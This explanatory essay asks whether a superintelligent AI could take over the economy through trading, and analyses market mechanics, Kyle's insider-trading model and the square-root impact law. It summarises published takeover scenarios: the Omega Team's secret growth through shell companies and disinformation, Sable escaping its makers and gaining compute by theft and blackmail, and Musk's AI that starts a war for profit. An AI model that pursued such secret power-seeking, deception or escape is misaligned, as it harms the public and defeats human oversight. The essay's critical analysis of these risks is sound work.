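# Could a superintelligent AI take over the economy through financial markets?

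## The question and the terms it needs

An economic takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains lasting control over an economy through trade, ownership or production, without armed force. In a violent takeover, the system gains control by killing, disabling or coercing the people who could resist. Financial markets are an obvious place for an economic takeover to begin, since trading is already electronic and traders who predict prices better than others make money. *The Awakening Marketplace*, for instance, treats investment as a problem well suited to a network of machines spread across the internet.

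Such scenarios usually involve a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Chess programs already outplay every human, but they are not superintelligences because they only play chess. A program that only traded better than humans would not be one either, though it might still carry out part of the scenario. The system would also have to be an AI agent, which plans and carries out actions with little human direction.

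The takeover question includes two others, whether an AI could gain great wealth before humans noticed and whether that wealth would amount to control. Both came up in a 2014 exchange under *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One reader worried that an equities-trading AI could gain trillions of dollars, where hedge funds gain billions, and so give its masters significant power. Another replied that the world would sooner shut its stock markets for good than tolerate such dominance by a single actor. They disagreed about how much power the money would give its holder, but neither asked whether trading could yield trillions. A later comment addressed this briefly, noting that the AI would have to be much better than its competition.

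A fortune consists mostly of claims that other people honor, such as shares, deposits and title deeds, so its owner can lose it if they stop honoring those claims. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, that he thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities.

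An AI could also gain control of the economy without owning it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an AI economy and a human economy competing for energy, land and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights, capture all physical capital and run the world economy as it pleased, in which case its earlier wealth would hardly matter.

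### Who ends up with the wealth

Most writing on AI takeover is about an AI that acts for itself. *a framework for thinking about ai power seeking* takes as its extreme case an AI, or a set of AIs, actively trying to take over the world. It notes that classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could do so very easily and by many paths. Without that assumption, the AI faces a harder choice about whether to seek power at all, and getting rich slowly becomes one option among several. Banks and brokers also want to know the beneficial owner of an account, the person who really controls an asset regardless of the name on the register. A self-directed AI would need a human or a company to fill that role.

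A small group of people could instead use an AI that does exactly what they ask. They already have legal identities, bank accounts and lawyers, and nothing in the AI has to go wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that explosive growth driven by AI would leave an even larger share of wealth with an even smaller share of people, companies or countries. If labor's share of income shrinks until most income comes from capital and land, people who own neither would find it increasingly hard to win back influence through work.

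*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AIs could also come to run the economy without any coordinated attempt to seize power. People can buy what they want because they have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work. If AI replaces that work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what people want. The paper also argues that firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions to machines, so even a manager who dislikes the trend has to join it.

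Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, humans struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without armed force, so a takeover through markets could still be harmful.

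*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes decisive risks, which strike in one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up past a critical threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence bit by bit. In financial markets, an AI with a plan to take over has to get rich faster than people can react, whereas an unplanned loss of human influence needs no secrecy, because the people concerned may be choosing each step themselves.

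### How much power counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. How large a lead that takes depends on the circumstances. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter test, under which the actor must be able, alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so.

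On that test, a very large shareholding is not decisive if a government can cancel it. Yet the same essay lists "industrial capture", along with drone swarms and biological weapons, among the pathways that might be sufficient by themselves. It argues that a decisive advantage need not end in warfare, though it is usually backed by force. The essay also describes a decisive advantage as less likely if AI improves over months or years, because several projects would advance together and none would have a massive lead.

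Commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this requirement was too strict, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

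### How a trade happens and why a large one moves the price

Looking at a single trade helps show what stands between a clever trader and such sums. A stock exchange keeps an order book for each share, which *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) describes as an electronic record of the outstanding buy and sell orders, organized by price. The orders waiting in the book are limit orders, which set the worst price the sender will accept. A market order sets no price and trades immediately at the best one available. According to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015), a limit order may get a better price but may never trade, while a market order is certain to trade but at a worse price.

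Here is a small book for an imaginary company.

| Waiting orders | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.50 | 200 |
| Sell | $20.30 | 40 |
| Sell | $20.10 | 30 |
| Sell | $20.00 | 50 |
| Buy | $19.90 | 60 |
| Buy | $19.80 | 80 |

Suppose a buyer sends a market order for 100 shares. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, fills it from the cheapest offer upward, taking the oldest offer first when prices are equal. The buyer gets 50 shares at $20.00, 30 at $20.10 and the last 20 at $20.30, for a total of $2,009. The cheapest remaining offer is now $20.30, so the order has raised the asking price by 30 cents. This is price impact, the price change that a trader's own buying or selling causes. *Empirical Study of Market Impact Conditional on Order-Flow Imbalance* (2020) calls the climb through successive prices "walking the book", and adds that modern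 markets have other procedures for an order too large to fill at the best price.

If the buyer immediately resold the 100 shares, the waiting buyers would take 60 at $19.90 and 40 at $19.80, for a total of $1,986. The buyer would lose $23 on the round trip. A trader who has pushed a price up has therefore not yet made any money.

Liquidity is how much of an asset traders can buy or sell quickly without moving its price much. If every quantity in the table were ten times larger, the order for 100 shares would fill entirely at $20.00 and leave the asking price unchanged. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* states that, in general, the more orders are waiting at each price, the less a market order moves the price.

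Now suppose one trader knows that the share will be worth $20.25 tomorrow, and nobody else does. She has an edge, which is a return beyond the market's normal reward for risk. She buys the 50 shares at $20.00 and the 30 at $20.10, then stops because the next offer costs more than the share will be worth. Her profit is $17. Having a million dollars in her account would not raise it, because she can profitably spend only $1,603. Traders call this limit the capacity of a strategy, meaning the amount of money it can use before price impact eliminates the edge. Her profit would be $170 in the book with ten times the orders.

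She could wait for new sell orders to arrive and buy more, but her purchases may give her away. *Limit Order Books* (2010) notes that trades might convey information to other traders, who then change their own orders, and it uses the broader term "market impact" to cover such reactions. If sellers guess why someone keeps buying, they raise their prices, and the secret loses its value before she has finished buying. How rich a superior trader can get depends a good deal on how quickly this happens in real markets and what formula describes it.

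### Efficient for whom?

Economists call a market efficient to the degree that its prices already reflect available information. Information is always available to someone in particular, and what a trader can work out from a fact matters as much as having it. A market can therefore be efficient relative to some traders while another could still do better, though people often take efficiency to rule this out. In the example, the market was efficient relative to every trader but one.

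Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an encyclopedia article on AI, defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't systematically predict any of its errors. Short-term prices in heavily traded markets come close to being efficient relative to ordinary people. A share price may fall sharply next month, which would make today's price wrong in hindsight, but someone who claims they can reliably predict 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies over a month is almost certainly mistaken.

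A market that humans cannot beat may still be beatable by a superintelligence, which could draw more from the same public filings and price records than any fund manager can. The gains would not necessarily be large, because some price changes come from events that even a superintelligence could not foresee from the information available. Whether a market is efficient also depends on who trades in it. If several equally capable AIs trade in the same market, its prices soon reflect what all of them can work out, and it becomes efficient relative to each of them.

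To profit from a predictable error, a trader must also be able to act on it. Traders can usually short shares, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Nobody can short an individual house, so an investor who correctly thinks a town's houses are overpriced has no direct way to profit. Investors can also see a company's mistake without being able to make money by correcting it. Arbital observes that a company's share price often rises just after it dismisses a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a mistake. An AI that owned the company could correct such a mistake, so a capable system has a reason to buy companies as well as trade their shares.

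It is not entirely clear how intelligent the system must be. A comment under the Arbital article objects that economic value does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. An AI might beat the market while remaining worse than people at politics or engineering, and would then have trouble later, when it needed those skills.

### The steps, and a route around the market

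A takeover that starts with trading needs most of the following to succeed.

1. The AI obtains starting capital. It might work for pay, manage a client's money or steal.
2. It multiplies that capital by trading on its edge, within the capacity of the markets it uses.
3. It may also move prices on purpose. Market manipulation means trading or spreading information in order to create a false price. A patient trader with a large edge could do without it.
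4. It converts money into control, by buying companies, infrastructure or political influence.
5. It keeps that control once people respond. Some responses are automatic, such as a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. Others take a court or a government.

A takeover requires every step to succeed, so it is less likely than the least likely step, and an AI that is good at one step may not be good at the next. *Superintelligence 8* summarizes Bostrom's book as saying that economic productivity counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that merely outperformed the best hedge fund would be far below that standard.

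An AI, or a firm that runs on AI, could also take over the economy without trading, by making goods and services more cheaply than humans do and putting the proceeds into more machines. In the 2014 exchange, one reader found a shipping conglomerate run by AI more worrying than a trading AI, because it would know how to act on the physical world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy model of how an early lead might widen. In the model, an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*, and one group is further along this curve than another. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's stays constant when *n* is 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, but keeps rising when *n* is above 1, even though both groups follow the same curve.

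A producer of this kind does not need to outguess other traders, and its growth is not limited by the orders available in a financial market. But its factories, power plants and warehouses are in known places, and Christiano expected a firm with productive assets to be confiscated.

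## How published scenarios have an AI gain economic power

The published scenarios differ most in where the AI's money comes from, and few rely heavily on trading. Trading matters most in two early accounts by Tim Tyler and Alexander Wissner-Gross. Both describe how a superintelligence might come to exist, and the superintelligence doesn't take anything over in either.

### Markets as a birthplace for superintelligence

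Tyler compares three places where the first superintelligence might appear: a search company, a government security agency and the stock market. In his "super trader" scenario, human traders and programs compete to decide where the world's capital should go, and no single machine wins. Programs gradually take over more of the work, until the market as a whole amounts to a very intelligent system spread across many countries.

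Tyler's argument in *The Awakening Marketplace* depends mainly on funding. Tyler cites the hedge fund manager James Simons, who earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007, essentially by using computers to trade. Sums like these explain why clever people would keep improving trading programs. They are weaker evidence that trading leads to control of an economy, since Simons would have needed more than 350 years at his 2007 income to earn a trillion dollars.

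Tyler's own worry is the goal such a system would pursue. Money is a poor stand-in for the things people value, so an AI whose only goal was to get more of it might take over the World Bank and print dollars. (The World Bank does not issue dollars, but taking over the Federal Reserve would have the same effect.) An AI told to accumulate gold might strip-mine the planet. Tyler suggests that telling it to accumulate a broad portfolio of valuable things would do less damage, though he thinks a complete portfolio would be extremely hard to put together. He still prefers this scenario to a military AI, partly because a system with many owners is less likely to serve only a few of them.

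In a December 2011 talk, Wissner-Gross, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Laboratory, predicted that the first superhuman AI would most likely come from quantitative finance or quantitative advertising, according to the minutes in PSW Science's *The 2,292nd Meeting of the Society* (2011). Firms in both fields make money by modeling human minds. A perfect financial system would predict the behavior of large groups well enough to move capital before demand existed, while a perfect advertising system would predict one person's preferences in the same way.

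Wissner-Gross also noted that programs already accounted for most of the trading volume in several major markets and acted within milliseconds, whereas light takes about 130 milliseconds to circle the Earth. Trading firms therefore had reason to pay for faster connections between continents and to place computers at the best points between exchanges. He thought the resulting network could support an intelligence physically as large as the planet.

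This is a good argument that finance would pay for fast computers, but a program that must respond within a millisecond has little time for reasoning. The prediction also looks less likely now than it did in 2011. It could still come true, since no superintelligence exists yet, but the most general AI systems so far have been language models like the one behind ChatGPT, which learned mostly from text.

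A superhuman trader may not be easier to build than a superintelligence, even though it only has to predict prices, because predicting them may require many other kinds of thinking. To predict a drug company's share price, a trader may have to work out whether the drug is effective, whether the regulator will approve it and whether a competitor will sue. A program that could do all of this would already be useful for much more than trading.

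### A portfolio worth starting a war for

Elon Musk's well-known example is a trading AI whose owner gives it too simple a goal. In a clip from Werner Herzog's film *Lo and Behold*, which Fortune (2016) published, Musk imagines a hedge fund that tells its AI to maximize the value of its portfolio. The AI shorts consumer companies, buys shares in defense companies and starts a war. Musk's point was that an AI could do terrible things while following people's instructions, without developing a will of its own.

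Musk described another version to a meeting of American governors in July 2017. According to GeekWire, the AI holds a portfolio heavy in defense shares, routes a passenger jet over a conflict zone, and sends the combatants an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Fortune (2017) adds that Musk expected such an AI to use fake news, spoofed email accounts and false press releases.

The hard part of this plan is starting the war. Anyone who knew a war was about to begin could profit from it without being especially good at trading. The AI also makes money without gaining lasting control over the economy, and an AI that can start wars at will already has a kind of power that its trading profits could not easily buy.

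Shortform's *The Negative Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, part of a guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, extends the same idea to a full takeover. An AI that maximizes the value of a portfolio might seek world domination because power would help it influence markets and seize assets. It might even remove humans from the market, since their moods make prices harder to predict. But it isn't clear what a price would mean in a market with no other traders. An AI that owned everything could assign its holdings any value, which is close to the problem Tyler saw with printing dollars.

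### The Omega Team

The most detailed of these stories opens *Life 3.0* (2017), by MIT professor Max Tegmark, and also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, has built Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at programming other AIs. Their colleagues know about the project, but not how close the team is to succeeding or what it plans to do next. The team then lets Prometheus start redesigning itself. The team controls Prometheus throughout, so this is a takeover by people who use an AI.

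By that evening, Prometheus can do about half the kinds of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay people small sums for jobs such as transcribing recordings. The team has already opened thousands of accounts under false names. For every dollar the team spends renting Amazon's computers, it earns more than two dollars from the tasks. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team then spends the money on more computers.

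Money that doubles every eight hours grows about 9% per hour, or eightfold in a day, so the team needs hardly any starting capital. A stake of $5,200 would become about $333,000 in two days. If the team then doubled that sum three times a day and set the profit aside each time, it would make $1 million a day. The growth stops at about that level because the team is running out of tasks and would attract attention by taking more.

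Even $1 million a day seems high for an operation that nobody notices. Tegmark describes tens of thousands of people competing for this work. If there were 50,000, $1 million a day would equal $20 per worker, so Prometheus would probably be doing a large share of the work on the site.

The team next considers the stock market and rejects it for two reasons. First, rules introduced after a crash the year before limit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else and that let traders make large bets with little money. Second, the team expects to beat other investors but to earn far more by selling its own products. Tegmark invented the crash and the rules, and he gives no figures for what Prometheus could earn by trading. The comparison is also a little unfair to trading, because the 9% per hour was available only on a few hundred thousand dollars, and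 a team taking in $1 million a day needs to know what it could earn on much larger sums.

The team at first favors computer games because it thinks $1 million of computing could produce a game that earns $250 million in a week, which it counts as doubling its money eight times in eight days. It drops the idea because a game needs full access to the player's computer, and Prometheus might use that access to escape. Films carry less risk, so the team starts a media company that sells animated series, with the first episode free and later ones at 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

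| Source of income | Time to double | Growth per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Online piecework | 8 hours | 9% |
| Computer games (planned only) | 1 day | 3% |
| Media company, from month one to month three | about 18 days | 0.16% |
| Ordinary investment at 9% a year | about 8 years | 0.001% |

Each source of income grows more slowly as it gets larger, even though the AI in the story is extraordinarily capable. Piecework doubles the team's money more than fifty times as fast as the media company doubles its revenue. The media row shows revenue growth while the others show returns on money invested, so the comparison is inexact, but the slowdown is clear enough.

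The media figures are also rather optimistic. Bringing in $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode would require selling about 204 million episodes daily, or more if many customers took the discount for a whole series. Even with better films, an unknown company would need hundreds of millions of people to hear about it, trust it with their payment details and find time to watch, all within three months.

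### From media revenue to world government

After three months, money is no longer the team's main problem. The team builds data centers through shell companies that hide its ownership. It hires scientists in many places and gives them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within two years the team has far better computer hardware than anyone else. Its companies sell new batteries, solar panels and drugs, and lawyers hide that the companies all have the same owner.

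The team uses news to gain political power. Within a year of starting Prometheus, it opens free news channels without advertising, which it deliberately runs at a loss. At first the channels serve mainly to win viewers' trust. About two years after the start, the team begins its main effort to persuade people. Its companies meanwhile hire laid-off workers for community projects and donate to local politicians. Tegmark notes that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of global income before Prometheus, so the team can win their votes with a modest share of its profits. Parties that support its program, which includes tax cuts and smaller armies, repeatedly win elections. Eventually, an alliance of the team's companies has a larger budget than all governments combined and acts as a world government.

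Trading comes up again near the end, when investment firms find that their trading programs no longer work because somebody always outsmarts them. Share prices fall around the world because the team's companies, which are mostly private, take business from listed ones. The rich lose much of their wealth, but they cannot agree on what to demand or organize a response in time.

The plan depends above all on secrecy. The team's chief executive warns that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop the team if they found out. The team therefore has to keep the secret for years while it hires thousands of people and becomes one of the largest media owners in the world. Some people suspect early on that the company has a powerful AI, but a disinformation campaign that costs a small part of its revenue misleads them. Tegmark does not explain why an intelligence agency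 or a tax authority would believe the disinformation.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more basic objection in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of the book. He thinks Tegmark assumes the most important part, that one small team could secretly get far ahead of the whole world within days. New technologies have mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead. Tegmark argues that a team that found a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but Hanson replies that this is little evidence about whether any team will find one.

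Hanson also doubts that a machine could first become generally intelligent and then learn particular skills from little data, because human students mostly learn specific skills and struggle to apply them even to slightly different problems. This part of his argument has held up less well, since language models learn from a broad mass of text and can then do many tasks that nobody trained them for individually. But his point about leads still holds, because these models needed enormous amounts of data and hardware, and several companies now sell similar ones.

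The Omega Team's income depends heavily on no other company having an AI like Prometheus. If a second company had one a few months later, it could sell equally good series for 30 cents, and a third could sell them for 10. Viewers would get most of the benefit, and the Omega Team would have much less money to spend on news channels.

### Trillions in a few years, control in fifteen

In another piece of fiction, a short dialogue, an AI called Pinky explains to its owner, Brian, why taking over the world would take at least 15 years. When Brian asks whether they should play the stock market, Pinky replies that trading will have a role, but that the market is already fairly efficient and they have little money to start with.

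Pinky plans to sell cognitive work instead. It expects to replace nearly all call centers and remote help desks, most of the media, all advertising and the entire software industry. Many customers would not be able to tell that its contracts or code were better, but they would notice the lower price and the pleasant service. Within a few years this would give Brian and Pinky a few trillion dollars and direct control of most media and software.

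An AI that charges half what humans do has to replace $4 trillion worth of human work to take in $2 trillion. Pinky's plan includes little about the great many people who would lose their income, though they would have a motive to object and, in a democracy, a vote.

The rest of the plan is slower. Pinky allows five years to dominate the media and another five to gain practical control over most government policy. It expects to have little influence over the big symbolic questions even then, because it thinks audiences shape those more than the media do. But the media have a good deal of influence over which candidates people take seriously, so Pinky could control many policies as long as it left the popular narratives alone.

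Even if Pinky controlled policy, it would not control what people do. Managers at every level would learn to meet its targets without doing what it wanted. Pinky could replace them with copies of itself, but the copies would develop different understandings of the world as they learned, and would then have the same trouble working together. Keeping them identical would require either banning learning or constantly synchronizing them, which takes a lot of resources when there are many copies. Pinky therefore needs to run everything from a single center. It expects existing leaders to refuse, and it could not remove them all without breaking many laws.

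An AI that chose to do without people would need robots, and robots need factories, power and spare parts. Pinky expects human labor to remain cheaper than robots for at least ten years. New technology would not come quickly either, since somebody has to build and run the experiments. For fusion power, Pinky expects research to go at most 100 times faster than today, with most of that gain coming from better funding decisions. The experiments would speed up less than tenfold, so finding a workable design would take at least two years.

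The dialogue imagines a world in which intelligence is not the main bottleneck, so it assumes that markets are reasonably efficient, coordination is hard and physical work is slow. Its author finds some of these barriers plausible but believes the real limits are weaker. The 15-year timeline is therefore neither a prediction nor a lower bound, but it shows how a takeover could remain slow after the AI has obtained the money.

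One reader thought the dialogue underrated the stock market and suggested that an advanced AI might make 2% a day by anticipating other traders. The author agreed that this was possible with a small account but expected it to be much harder with a large one. At 2% per trading day, $1 million would become about $147 million after one year and more than $3 trillion after three. Whether trading could finance a takeover therefore depends almost entirely on how soon that growth would stop.

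### Money as a means

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats money as one resource among several. *Superintelligence 8* lists six abilities that could help an AI take control of the world, including strategy, hacking and economic productivity. An economically productive AI could earn money to spend on the takeover, while one that was good at hacking could steal it. Bostrom also describes an AI that improves itself until it may have all six abilities, and only then prepares its takeover in secret. Self-improvement is the most important step in his account because an AI that has completed it could get money in several ways.

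Money has a similar role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it and then needs hardware to run it on. It gains access to 2,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most modern AI, through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting computers from existing server farms. This is a hundredth of the 200,000 processors the company used for an overnight test, so the financial barrier is quite low.

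Over the next two months, copies of a smaller version of Sable run scams and also earn money honestly as remote freelancers, using generated video in job interviews. Sable bribes researchers and funds foreign laboratories that have lax oversight. It also sabotages rival AI projects, which answers the objection about competitors in a way that Tegmark's story does not. Sable releases a virus that kills much of humanity, and robots take over the work of the dead. Sable never tries to own the economy. By this report's definitions, this is a violent takeover that money only helps to prepare.

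In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking, so it would not always need money. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. A newly escaped AI would still have to build the kind of organization and reputation those bosses already had when they went to prison.

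If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you pick this setup?* describes the book's story about an AI called Sable as an illustration, and rests the book's case on the arguments in its first part. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from the same source, explains that the story uses an especially slow and comprehensible version of Sable's expansion, partly to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

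Having many ways to get rich helps an AI only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose it has ten, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If all ten succeed or fail together, depending on whether banks detect the AI's accounts, the chance is still 10%. Freelancing, fraud and trading all require accounts, so their risks are probably not independent, though stolen cryptocurrency might avoid the banks for a while.

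Theft is also a familiar idea outside the literature on AI risk. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, jokes that the generic business model for AI is to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money and then do that. *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (Levine, 2025) suggests that a science-fiction AI should answer by stealing everyone's cryptocurrency. Thieves face less competition from honest investors, but they have to hide what they take, which gets harder as the sums grow.

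### What the scenarios leave unargued

In the dialogue, and in the stories by Tegmark and by Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI earns money from work that people can do remotely. Such work suits a system with no body and needs little capital. But the AI starts as a supplier that depends on human customers, websites and payment companies. Any of them could stop dealing with it if they found out what it was doing, so the writers have to explain how it stays hidden or why nobody minds. Tegmark relies on false identities and good publicity, while Yudkowsky and Soares's AI, Sable, has human helpers and keeps its activities quiet.

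They also concentrate the gains in one actor. Tegmark gives the Omega Team no serious rival, and the dialogue has only one AI. Tyler's market has many competing agents, so it has no single winner. A world with many AIs and no winner could still be bad for people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in their work on gradual disempowerment, but no single actor would gain a fortune with which to buy control.

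The scenarios mostly assume that wealth turns into power. Tegmark devotes much of his story to this step, but he has voters, journalists and governments respond the way the team needs. The dialogue is more careful here and concludes that trillions of dollars and control of the media would still leave existing leaders able to refuse.

None of these scenarios works out what a superintelligence could earn by trading. Tyler cites the income of one successful human, and the figure of 2% a day in the discussion of the dialogue was a guess. The team in Tegmark's scenario expects much better returns than other investors get, but Tegmark never says how large those returns would be or how much money could earn them.

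## How much a trader with superior information can earn

At the 2% a day that the dialogue's reader suggested, a trader would multiply her money about 147 times in a year of 252 trading days, and turn $1 million into $3.2 trillion in three years. After five years she would have about $69 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's annual output, so the growth has to stop well before then.

The calculation assumes that a trader could earn the same percentage return on $1 trillion as on $1 million. To match it, she would have to make about $62 billion on the last day of the third year.

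### A trader who knows the true value

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) calculates how much a trader can earn from perfect information. The model has three kinds of participants. The informed trader knows exactly what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to new information about the asset. Market makers take the other side of everyone's orders and set the price.

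In the simplest version, trading happens in a single round. The informed trader and the noise traders send their orders without seeing each other's, and the market makers see only the total. Heavy buying could mean the informed trader has good news, or just that the noise traders happened to buy a lot, so the market makers raise the price part of the way, to their best estimate of the value. They compete with each other and make no profit on average.

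The price then rises by a fixed amount, *λ*, for each share of net buying. Suppose the market expected a value of *p* and the true value is *v*. An informed trader who buys *x* shares can expect a profit of *x*(*v* − *p* − *λx*), since each extra share raises the price she pays for all of them. Her profit is highest when *x* equals (*v* − *p*)/(2*λ*), which is half the quantity that would push the price to *v*.

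*λ* depends on two standard deviations, which measure how far a quantity typically is from its average. If *N* is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order and *S* is that of the asset's value, *λ* is *S*/(2*N*). Market makers are more suspicious of a large order when the asset's value is more uncertain, and less suspicious when there is more noise trading. Substituting this *λ* into the profit formula and averaging over all possible values of the asset gives an expected profit of ½*NS*.

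If the market expects a share to be worth $50, *S* is $2 and *N* is 1 million shares, each million shares of net buying raises the price by $1. If the true value is $52, the informed trader buys 1 million shares, expects to push the price to $51 and makes $1 million. If it is $54, she buys 2 million shares at about $52 and makes $4 million. If it is $50.50, she makes $62,500. Her average profit over all possible values is $1 million per round.

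Being more intelligent would not improve her estimate of the value, because she already knows it exactly. She might still gain by predicting something else, such as the noise traders' orders. If the market makers didn't know she could do this, the same equations give an average profit of $1.25 million. Once they knew, they would raise the price twice as fast in response to net buying, and her average profit would fall back to exactly $1 million.

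The informed trader earns more if she has more time to trade. In Kyle's model of continuous trading, she can spread her orders over the whole day. Her expected profit is then exactly double, or $2 million in the example, and the price reaches the true value by the end of the day. Her profit also doubles if the noise traders trade twice as much, because she can then trade twice as much without affecting prices any more than before.

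Suppose the trader with $1 million gets one single-round chance like this every day. She can make 2% a day until her account reaches $50 million, which takes 198 trading days. From then on she makes $1 million a day however much money she has. After three years she has about $608 million, instead of the $3.2 trillion she would have if she kept making 2% a day. Continuous trading would bring the $608 million to about $1.1 billion.

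An AI could earn more by discovering bigger secrets, which would raise *S*, or by trading more assets. But Kyle's result depends on strong assumptions, including that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. In real markets, it moves the price only about 1.4 times as far, which matters a lot for anyone trading very large amounts.

### How far a real order moves the price

Traders usually split a large order into many small ones and send them over minutes or hours. Researchers call the whole series a metaorder. On average, its effect on the price follows the square-root law:

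*I* = *Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is the price change by the end of the metaorder, as a fraction of the price. *Q* is the size of the metaorder, *V* is the day's total trading volume, and *σ* is the daily volatility, roughly how far the price moves on a typical day. *Y* is close to 1. If *Y* is 1 and a share's price typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2%, and an order four times as large moves it by 0.4%.

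The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which analyzed every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019. Most earlier studies used the records of particular investment firms, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa made one estimate of the exponent for each heavily traded stock, or two if the stock traded heavily both before and after a change to the exchange's computers. The exponent would be 0.5 for an exact square root, and their 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489. Simulated prices that followed an exact square root also gave 0.489, so the small shortfall probably comes from the estimation method.

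In *The "double" square-root law* (2025), Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues also used Tokyo data to test whether price impact depends on who is trading. They shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial metaorders, which had the same average impact as the real ones. An order therefore seems to move the price because of its size, not because other traders work out what the buyer knows.

A superintelligent trader's orders would not necessarily move prices more than anyone else's just because it knew more. But it could not avoid moving prices by looking uninformed, and trading more slowly would not help much either. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, give the example of two orders of equal size, one traded at 1% of market volume and the other at 0.1%. Both move the price by about the same amount, although the second takes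 ten times as long.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about the exact shape of the curve. *Beyond the square root* (2014), which uses several million American metaorders, presents evidence for a logarithmic curve. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), Vasaikar compared the logarithmic and square-root curves on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that the square root fitted better. This is weaker evidence than the Tokyo studies, since it covers one company and Vasaikar had to reconstruct the metaorders from anonymous data. Both curves flatten as orders grow, so the choice between them matters less here than the difference between either one and Kyle's straight line.

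The law also has a limited range. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, researchers typically observe it for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's volume, so a trader who wanted to buy half the day's volume could not rely on it. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the execution must be neither too fast nor too slow.

### The best size for an order

These measurements let us calculate how much a given edge is worth. A trader buys her first shares before the price has moved much, so her average price is below the final price. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) describes the price change during a metaorder as growing with the square root of the fraction completed, so the price has made half its move when a quarter of the order is done. Averaged over the whole order, the extra cost is two thirds of the final impact, a figure that *A Million Metaorder Analysis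 of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) also gives for a square-root law.

If her edge is *E*, meaning that she expects the price to rise by that fraction for reasons that have nothing to do with her own buying, her profit on an order of size *Q* is

*Q* × (*E* − ⅔*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*)).

A larger order earns the edge on more money but also costs more per share. The trader maximizes her profit by buying until her own price impact equals her edge, which takes an order of *V* × (*E*/*Yσ*)². On average, she loses two thirds of the edge to price impact and keeps one third as profit.

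Suppose $10 billion of a share changes hands each day, which is true only of the most heavily traded companies. With *Y* equal to 1 and *σ* equal to 2%, different edges give these results:

| Edge | Best order | Share of the day's volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $156 million | 1.6% | $130,000 |
| 0.5% | $625 million | 6.25% | $1.04 million |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | 25% | $8.3 million |
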